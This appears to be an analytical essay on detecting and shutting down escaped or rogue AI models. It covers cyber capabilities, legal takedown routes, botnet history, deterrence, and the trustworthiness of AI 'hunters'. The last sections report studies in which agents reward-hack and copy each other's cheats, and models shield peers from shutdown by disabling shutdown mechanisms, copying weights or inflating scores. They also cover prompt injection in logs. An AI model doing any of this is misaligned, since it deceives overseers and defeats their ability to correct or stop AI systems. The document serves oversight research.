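Real products have proved harder than the simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. It also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once, in a separate set that included evasion. This is some evidence that it can avoid detection, though an escaped model might not get several attempts.

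Attackers don't need the leading models for every job. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated networks cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models are weaker, but they let an attacker try many more targets for the same money.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

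AI has also greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. That means only about 4% were marked as fixed.

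In the zero-day formula, D counts only flaws that the defender has fixed. Suppose each side finds five of ten flaws. If the defender fixes all five, the attacker has 2.5 usable flaws on average. If the defender fixes only 4% of the flaws it finds, the attacker has 4.9. Even a defender that found all ten flaws would gain little at that rate. Using more copies to search for flaws would not solve this problem, but copies might help maintainers write and test patches.

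The ledger probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Some of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed. It covers one company's programme, and not every flaw in it would help an escaped model reach a computer with powerful chips. But the ledger counts a flaw as fixed once a patch exists, even though many organisations take weeks or months to install patches.

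Some large projects are keeping up better. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. A project with one volunteer maintainer could hardly do the same.

In VulnCheck's wider figures, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were on record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025, as Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Investigators also discover some exploitation late or never, so the count would leave out an intruder that stayed hidden.

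The share is low mainly because attackers can usually get in with old flaws and stolen passwords, so they have no interest in most new flaws. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new. The models that reached real companies' systems during tests over the summer mostly got in by similarly basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

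An escaped model would probably start the same way, so hunters could make this harder by having copies check machines with AI chips for exposed passwords and missing patches. This is routine work that needs no new discoveries. These counts don't measure how often anyone would notice a model that had already got in.

### The window for stopping a project

Hunters don't have unlimited time, because a rogue project's AI may improve until they can no longer handle it. To stop it before then, they need

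time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the project's AI exceeds the hunters' ability

This condition is only a rough guide. A large force might still defeat a slightly more capable opponent, and a project could do serious harm before it became more capable than the hunters. But it shows why a delay in any of the three steps and the hunters' own rate of progress both matter.

Suppose the hunters' model starts with a lead equal to six months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025. If the hunters never upgrade and the project improves at that pace, it catches up in about 183 days. If the hunters take 60 days to detect the project, 30 to decide and 14 to stop it, they finish in 104 days, about 79 days before it would have caught up.

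The pace has since increased, at least at one company. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A project improving at twice the old pace would close the six-month lead in about 91 days, and the same hunters would be 13 days too late. If AI copies cut detection time from 60 days to 30, the hunters would be in time again.

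Upgrading the hunters changes the calculation. The window is then

lead ÷ (project's rate of progress − hunters' rate of progress)

If the hunters improve at the old pace and the project improves 1.5 times as fast, the hunters' six-month lead lasts 12 months. If both rates double, it lasts six months. If the hunters improve at least as fast as the project, they keep their lead.

METR's estimate is therefore worrying mainly if the rogue project benefits from the speed-up. A hidden project with fewer chips and researchers would probably not match Anthropic's pace, and an escaped model with only enough hardware to run itself might not improve at all. Defenders who quickly received Anthropic's newest models would increase their lead over such projects. The danger is much greater if a project steals Anthropic's research methods or if a model starts a rogue deployment inside the company. A project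 that stole the best model's weights would start with a model as capable as the defenders' own.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Cyber tests also suggest that a lead can disappear quickly. AISI spent five months building a network called Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for longer than it did. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at it, but by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every run. If a company had judged its defences safe because Sol could not break them, that judgement would have been out of date within a few months.

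Anyone can start a rogue AI project with published weights, so the initial lead of those hunting for rogue projects depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones. The Decoder reports that open models trailed leading models by about four months on some cyber tests and about seven months on another, The Last Ones. In 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

A lead of four to seven months could still be a large advantage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Faster progress makes each month of lead more useful, but hunters who fail to upgrade also lose their lead sooner.

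### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks defenders can survive being somewhat behind attackers. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario in which one AI system becomes vastly powerful and kills everyone by 2030. Buterin objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI transforms the world while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by then, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and disease sensors in buildings.

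He roughly estimates that better air quality might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These measures would work whether or not anybody had found the AI that released the disease.

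Buterin also expects defence to win eventually in cybersecurity, because developers with good enough AI could find every serious flaw before they released their software. He suggests that a superintelligent AI that could not write secure code would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good point about new software, but it is less convincing for the old software that hospitals and power companies already run, since somebody would have to replace or repair it without interrupting their work. That could be slow, judging by the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger that nobody had marked as fixed.

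His argument depends on defenders being close behind the leader, and he writes that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead. His argument also requires that the leading AI does not control all the local police and security systems, cannot hack every defence at once, and cannot persuade people to stop defending themselves. He acknowledges that some of his proposals look unrealistic if powerful AI arrives soon, and that his case is stronger if it takes longer.

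Buterin is more sceptical of hunting. Kokotajlo's remark about armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves repeats a line from this essay, where Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralised surveillance system and use it to attack. He still supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and notes that the technology for securing chips would also help to verify such a treaty, so in practice his approach overlaps with that of those who favour hunting.

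They conflict over who should have good models. Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough that no single actor gets far ahead, and thinks hostility to open-source AI is increasingly risky. Wider access would let more organisations use capable models for defence, but every rogue project would also have a better model to start from.

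## From a finding to a shutdown

Once hunters confirm a finding, someone with authority must act on it. Who has that authority depends mostly on where the computers are.

| Where the project runs | Who may act | What they need | Likely time | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own computers | The company's staff | An internal rule or a manager's decision | Minutes to hours | Tracing the jobs, passwords and files involved |
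| A commercial cloud in a cooperating country | The provider, or police | A breach of contract, or evidence that satisfies a judge | Hours for one account, months for a network in many countries | Linking accounts, preparing evidence and legal requests |
| A state-backed project abroad | The host government, or rival states | Treaty rights, or a political decision to use pressure or force | Days under a strong treaty, otherwise months or never | Analysing evidence, but little of the negotiation |

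### On a developer's own computers

A company can switch off its own machines without asking a court, and stopping a job may take seconds. The company doesn't need much proof to pause a job, because a pause is cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, halting a training run on 10,000 chips for half an hour wastes $10,000, and the run can then continue from its last saved state.

Most of the delay comes from people deciding how serious the case is, as OpenAI's slow response in July showed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent approach to escalating risks in AI companies' published safety frameworks, and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. AI copies could help staff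 prepare and carry out the shutdown, for example by listing every job, password and stored file that belongs to the rogue agents so that staff can remove them together.

If the company's managers refuse to stop, outsiders have few quick ways to make them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, but it doesn't let officials order a shutdown. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a company withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, though the company might still run it internally.

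### On a commercial cloud

A cloud provider can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms of service. Providers already do this automatically to spammers and people who pay with stolen cards, so they could shut down a single account running an escaped model within hours of a convincing report.

In the United States, police generally need a court order or a warrant to get customer records from a provider, although the provider may hand them over voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Running a model on a rented server is legal, so police would probably have to show that somebody, or the model itself, had stolen the weights, hacked a computer or committed fraud. That could be difficult if the weights are public and the model pays its bills.

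Courts can also authorise police to change software on innocent people's machines. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to delete web shells from hundreds of hacked American servers without asking the owners first.

Records held abroad take longer to get. Ordinary legal-assistance requests between governments take about ten months on average, according to the European Commission. An AI copy could draft such a request in minutes, but that would save days at most. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to demand data directly from a provider in another member country, and the provider must comply within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. An agreement to use the eight-hour procedure for escaped models would save much more time than faster drafting.

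### What botnet takedowns achieved

A botnet is a network of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. Botnet takedowns are the best record of authorities trying to remove self-spreading software from machines they don't own.

The Conficker worm began to spread on 21 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions, so Conficker's author only had to register one of them. An informal group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and blocked the addresses or registered them first. The group had no official sponsor and relied mainly on the cooperation of ICANN, which coordinates domain names,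 and of the registries that sell them.

The author then released a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 top-level domains, many of them national. Defenders had less than three weeks to organise blocking in over 100 countries. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 each day, so if defenders missed one address, about 1% of the infected computers would contact it that day, or 10,000 out of a million. Those computers could then pass the update directly to others.

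The group mostly kept Conficker's author from using the botnet, although nearly a million computers received the new version. The group had much less success at removing the worm from infected computers. A year after Conficker appeared, 5 to 13 million machines still carried its early versions, even though the patch had come out before the worm.

GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had infected an estimated 500,000 to 1 million computers, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The infected computers passed instructions to one another, so the network was hard to disable by seizing a few servers. The takedown began on 30 May 2014, after months of technical analysis and legal work (CrowdStrike, *GameOver*, 2014). *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* (2014) sets out the FBI's evidence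 for an emergency restraining order, which the government requested under seal and without notifying the defendants. Civil and criminal court orders then let the FBI redirect the infected computers to substitute servers and collect their internet addresses, so others could help the victims. Police in more than ten countries took part.

Six weeks later, the criminals had lost control of all or nearly all the active infected computers, but the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. At that rate, cleaning 90% of them would take more than eight months. The alleged administrator, a Russian, was not in custody. Sophos reports that a new version of the malware appeared on 10 July, although the authorities still controlled the old network.

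Emotet, first seen in 2014, sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over its several hundred servers from the inside, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says that investigators had lawfully gained access to servers abroad and identified about 1.6 million apparently infected computers. Police replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers then downloaded this file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals.

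On 25 April, another update uninstalled Emotet from roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*. This clean-up was much more thorough than the other two, but The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet was running again almost ten months after the January takedown. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues observed another botnet, Trickbot, spreading it. Trickbot had survived the loss of 94% of its core servers in October 2020.

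### How an AI that adapts would differ

The takedowns worked as well as they did because an infected computer does little new without instructions. Defenders could prevent most of the harm by cutting off its controllers' access, without removing the software. A copy of an escaped model needs no instructions, so isolating it from the other copies would not stop it. Hunters would have to find and remove every copy.

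Removing every copy of a model requires extreme reliability. If hunters know of 200 machines running the model and have an independent 99% chance of removing it from each, at least one copy survives 87% of the time. Even at 99.9%, at least one survives 18% of the time.

Removing the copies one at a time would also warn the rest, so a good takedown has to happen everywhere at once. If ten countries each have an independent 80% chance of being ready within a week, there is only an 11% chance that all ten will be. Hunters would have to choose between waiting while the model spreads and acting before some countries are ready.

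An AI might also adapt faster than the criminals did. Conficker's author took about five weeks to release a second version and two more months to release the one that generated 50,000 addresses. An AI could change its methods within hours of losing a copy. It would probably be harder to trick with a false update, since it could inspect the file before running it.

The defenders would have one large advantage, because a capable model needs powerful chips and could run on far fewer machines than the Conficker worm. Conficker could hide on millions of home computers because it used little of their processing power. A backup of the model's weights can sit on any large disk without using chips, but it is harmless until a person or a program starts it.

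AI labour could help most with cleaning infected computers, which was the weakest part of the Conficker and GameOver Zeus operations. The FBI's Emotet warnings went to more than 20 American hosting providers and to authorities in over 50 countries, who then had to find and help the owners. AI copies could contact every owner in their own language and guide them through removing the malware. An hour of help for each of five million owners would cost $175 million with human workers at $35 an hour, or about $1 million with a model as cheap to run as DeepSeek's was in 2025. Owners would have to trust the message, though. During the Conficker outbreak, criminals sent emails selling fake removal kits.

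### RAND's last resorts

If an AI had already spread around the world, patiently cleaning it out might be too slow. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. He assumes that the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat. Most of these measures could make sense only in that situation.

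| Option | Reach | Collateral damage | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | A strong pulse over about 100,000 km² per explosion | Power grids, telecommunications and electronics, with a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and the AI may have backups |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Nearly the whole internet, if almost all the largest network operators take part | Banking, industrial controls, public safety and the defenders' own communications | Most of the operators are probably outside the US, and the AI may find other routes |
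| Shutting down the root servers for domain names | Most lookups of names worldwide, after about a day | Much the same as withdrawing routes | The AI can use numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | Most traffic, by targeting the 10–20 largest exchanges and key cables | Much the same, and whole regions may lose their connection | Private links and satellites would still work |
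| "Digital vermin", self-copying programs that use up computing power | Any machine they can break into | Innocent owners lose computing power too | The AI may defeat them |
| "Hunter/killer AI" that deletes the rogue AI | Any machine it can break into | Possibly small, unless people lose control of it | Restrictions that keep it safe may make it too weak |

The nuclear option depends on an electromagnetic pulse that creates damaging voltages in wires. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at more than 75% of peak strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside by a factor of ten, and data centres may be built similarly. Nobody could find out how well the attack works without carrying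 it out, and it would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers.

Shutting down the domain-name system looks easier politically, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But an AI could store the numerical addresses that domain names stand for and keep communicating, while hospitals and banks struggled. Any internet shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate removing them without the internet.

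Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, but calls them highly speculative. Hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for chips. He worries most that hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its opponent, which would make it hard to control.

This worry is weaker for a human-level AI that works with permission. Vermeer's hunter/killer has to break into machines and keep its access, whereas an AI authorised by the owners or a court can log in normally and needs far less freedom. But permission is available only in cooperating countries, and arranging it takes time. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because no measure one country can take alone is likely to be reliable. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but says these would probably be better wherever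 the target's location is known.

### When a government is behind the project

A court order has little force against a foreign government. Unless that government agrees to stop, other countries have to rely on treaty rights, economic pressure or sabotage.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include challenge inspections, which follow up a suspicion, and four include kill-switches for chips. Once inspectors control a site, the operator can easily stop it by cutting the power to every chip from a single point.

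Getting inspectors into a site is harder. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has one of the strongest challenge inspection procedures of any treaty, a country can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before giving them access to the site. A project could copy 100 gigabytes of model weights elsewhere in minutes. The inspectors might find the chips and stop an unfinished training run, but they couldn't be sure of recovering a finished model. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years, which suggests that political reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

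**Sanctions.** Restricting sales of chips and equipment can make the next training run smaller, but a government that already has its chips can finish a 90-day run before the sanctions do much damage. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons repeatedly despite UN sanctions. Threatening sanctions in advance may work better, particularly against a government that depends on imported chips.

**Sabotage.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage already restrains governments. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

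Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals. It could lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. They could begin with covert operations that degrade a training run, then escalate to more open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If each state expects this response, none should attempt the race. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is happening inside them.

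Deterrence works only if a government believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, would notice its project in time and would risk a war to stop it. States have often held back even when the danger was easier to recognise, which is partly why North Korea has nuclear weapons. An AI project also has no clear moment, comparable to a nuclear test, when it becomes intolerable. Rivals might keep waiting for better evidence until it was too late, or attack a harmless project.

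Sabotage may not delay a project for long either. Developers save the progress of training runs regularly and already handle frequent hardware failures, so an attack that only crashes the computers might set them back a few hours. The Stuxnet worm, usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. Destroying the chips would delay training longer, but would also be much more likely to start a war. If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, attackers may not know what to hit.

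AI hunters could make deterrence more stable by giving governments better evidence about their rivals' projects. They could also undermine it if one side's hunters could disable all of the other's projects, since the weaker side might then attack first. MAIM would do little against an escaped model because there is no government behind it to deter, although two rival governments might cooperate to stop it.

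*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the United States more resilient and better at countering AI-enabled military threats, without trying to win the AGI race or slow it down. This avoids the risks of sabotage but leaves a dangerous project running.

### The US–China incident channel

Governments may also need to work out whether anyone ordered an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the answer would shape the international response. Without a clear answer, a government might blame a rival and retaliate.

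A direct line between governments could help prevent this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China each said they had agreed to set one up. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while China's State Council referred to "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that the incident line was only a plan.

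As of 12 November, the U.S. and Chinese governments were still developing a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They also plan to exchange good practices for testing advanced models.

Even once the channel works, it will only carry messages. Neither country will gain a right to inspect the other's data centres or order a shutdown. The channel would be most useful for stopping an escaped model that both governments wanted to stop, because one could tell the other which servers to check. A government running a secret project could deny it, so the channel would be much less useful in that case. AI copies could prepare and translate the evidence within minutes, but officials would still have to decide how much to reveal about how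 they got it.

### Shutdown powers granted in advance

Governments and companies could avoid some of these delays by authorising AI hunters to act without waiting for a person. This makes sense for a particular kind of alarm if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

The hunters should act alone only if p is greater than C ÷ (C + L), where p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the extra harm the project would do while people decided, and C is the harm from wrongly cutting off an innocent user during that time. The table shows the result for three hypothetical users when waiting would cause $1 million of extra harm.

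| User | Harm from a wrongful shutdown | How likely the alarm must be to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's account | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Online business | $100,000 | 9% |
| Hospital | $10 million | 91% |

In the earlier example of a secret model with recognisable weights, about 90% of alarms were real. That would be enough to justify suspending the business automatically, but not quite enough for the hospital. For published models, only one alarm in 1,100 was real, which is too few to justify automatically suspending even the hobbyist.

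L includes only the harm that a faster decision would prevent, so it depends on how quickly the model spreads and how long people take to decide. If each copy makes another every three hours, one copy becomes 16 in a 12-hour night, but a duty officer who decides within half an hour would usually still face just one. If a copy needs 13 days to make another, waiting until morning adds little harm. Paying for a duty officer around the clock may therefore prevent most of the harm that automatic powers would, with fewer mistakes.

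A low error rate can still affect many people. If a second check removed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier search of cloud accounts, 100 would remain. Repeating the search weekly would then cut off about 5,200 innocent customers a year.

Copies of one model with the power to shut down computers could also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash disrupted airlines and hospitals, and people had to repair many of the machines by hand. A rogue AI might even provoke such a mistake by making the defenders' own servers look infected.

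Limits on the hunters' powers would reduce these risks. Hunters could be allowed to pause a program and save its contents but not delete anything, and each pause could end after an hour unless a person renewed it. A cap on the number of simultaneous pauses would limit the damage if many hunters made the same mistake. Pausing programs at hospitals and power companies could require a person's approval. But pausing one copy of a rogue AI may warn the others, so hunters who have found part of a larger network may do better to wait and then pause all the copies at once.

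Automatic shutdowns are easiest to justify on a developer's own computers, where a mistake mostly hurts the developer, which can restart the work. A cloud provider could reasonably use them too if its contracts mention them and it compensates customers for wrongful suspensions.

Giving AI the power to attack another country's projects would be far more dangerous. Monitoring the power use of data centres worldwide would cause about 30 false alarms a day, so a system that answered each alarm with a cyberattack would hit innocent sites every day, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons. A rival with its own automatic system might retaliate before anyone on either side had looked at the evidence. When the suspected project belongs to another state, the hunters could still collect evidence and alert the responsible officials, who would decide whether to use the incident channel.

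## Whether the AI hunters can be trusted

Officials can act only on what the AI hunters report. Officials can check a false report, but if a copy finds an escaped model and leaves it out of its report, they see the same thing they would if there were nothing to find.

Human organisations guard against corruption by having several people check the same case. If 1% of inspectors take bribes and two randomly chosen inspectors visit each site, both will be corrupt about once in 10,000 visits. Using several copies of one model doesn't reduce the risk in this way, because if there is a 1% chance that training has taught the model to hide certain findings, there is a 1% chance that every copy hides them. The copies might also favour the AI they are hunting, especially if it is another copy of the same model.

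### How cheating spreads

Even hunters with no loyalty to their target could fail by taking shortcuts that satisfy whatever checks their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether agents pick up such shortcuts from one another. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to fool the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

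Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
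| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated when the record was empty and they had no example to copy. Thirty of 68 did so when the instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with four of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out.

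Vaid tested networks of 256 agents, planting one cheater in each and showing every agent the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

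AI hunters would also need a shared record to avoid searching the same accounts twice. Suppose their system marks an account as clear whenever a copy files a report in the right format. One copy might file reports without reading the logs, and others might see that those reports were accepted and do the same. The 5,650 copies in the earlier example could then wrongly clear more than a million accounts a day.

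The hunters' managers could reduce this risk by sharing only the list of finished accounts, without the reports. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system accepts any work. Starting fresh copies should also help. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

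Models differ greatly, and about 80% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites an experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A good record on one kind of task may therefore not carry over to another.

### Whether models report or shield other models

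Some models protect other AIs from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models on tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. Without being told to, all eight sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its test scores or copying its weights elsewhere.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates of models protecting each other. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, which also obstructs the work, but at least people know about it.

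A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general effect in five models, though some rates differed considerably from those in the original study. Another test in the replication replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so they do not seem to have a special loyalty to other AIs. This is only partly reassuring, because a hunter that spares its target out of general sympathy still lets it escape.

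The models did less to protect an AI they had worked badly with, and an escaped model might never have worked with the hunters. Within one family of models, the smaller ones were generally more protective of other AIs. This matters if defenders use small, cheap models to decide which cases go to a better model.

Agents can also recognise wrongdoing without reporting it. In the July incident, METR found only a handful of agents that considered reporting what was happening. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents that found the message board were mostly already looking for ways to cheat. Hunters would not be selected in that way.

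Training in teams may weaken reporting further. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed agents as they trained on rewards shared by the whole team. The agents still refused to approve unsafe products or take control from people, and they mostly still recognised what was wrong. But they reported to humans less in two of three scenarios, although in one of these reporting later recovered. The decline may have happened because the training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team.

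AI models are much more likely to report harmful messages between AIs when asked to. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, had four models look up facts on a simulated message board, where one AI had left a note for another. Some notes asked for something harmful, such as cancelling a booking and hiding the change. When the harmful note was in plain text, the models told their user about a message to another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. With one added sentence asking them to report such messages, they did so in 127 of 128. For notes in a simple cipher, the instruction raised the number of reports from none to 70, though a safety filter cut many of those sessions short.

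Hunters would be instructed to report what they find, since reporting is their job. They would be less reliable about reporting things that nobody thought to ask for. In September 2026 two hotlines opened for AI agents to report misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Hunters could send a finding there if their own supervisors ignored it.

### When a model judges its own work

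An AI hunting a copy of itself might be lenient even if it has no loyalty to that copy. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge the risk or quality of actions. The models judged an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier step in the conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction.

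The bias was much weaker when the model saw the same action in a fresh conversation, and telling it that the same model had written the code did not produce the bias. A fresh copy should therefore be a much better judge than the copy that did the work. Vaid's AI reviewer, for example, was the same model as the agents that cheated so often, but it approved only one of 172 cheats. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that a judge reading text from a model with the same weights did not favour that model.

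These results concern unintended leniency in models that were not trying to help each other. A model that deliberately protected its copies might behave quite differently in a real hunt than in these tests.

### Text that misleads its reader

An AI investigator reads both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Logs contain text written by outsiders, which might include a false explanation or something that looks like an order from the hunters' managers. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. A human analyst can also believe a false explanation in a log, but would rarely mistake log text for an order.

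Guey and colleagues told their models to treat what they read as evidence and never as permission to change the task. The models produced a harmful outcome in six of 512 sessions with harmful notes, or about 1%. That is low, but the notes were simple and their writers did not adapt to the models. Copies of one model would also tend to be misled by the same text.

Missing or altered records are another problem, as the false outputs in some of OpenAI's transcripts showed. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on logs from an energy system. When the auditor had examples to follow and had to support its alerts with evidence, it caught 14 of 18 attacks, with five false alarms. A model that judged each log in a single pass caught 13, with 16 false alarms. According to the study, success on intact logs does not show how an auditor will perform when evidence is missing or corrupted.

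### Checking the hunters

Having a second company's model recheck cases reduces the chance that a hidden fault in one model affects every report. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human and AI auditors noticed different faults in the same projects. One OpenAI model fully identified two faults that no human had found even partially. Rechecking requires a second round of computing, often with a weaker model.

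Defenders may not need to fully audit everything the hunters do. In two small simulations, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used a check that takes little compute to decide which steps needed a full audit. This still detected every attack, and it reduced the number of tokens by 82% in one simulation and 86% in the other.

Potter and colleagues' models could change shutdown settings and move weights because they had access to both. Hunters with permission only to read records could do neither, though they could still write a misleading report. This would delay responses, because another system or a person would have to carry out each one.

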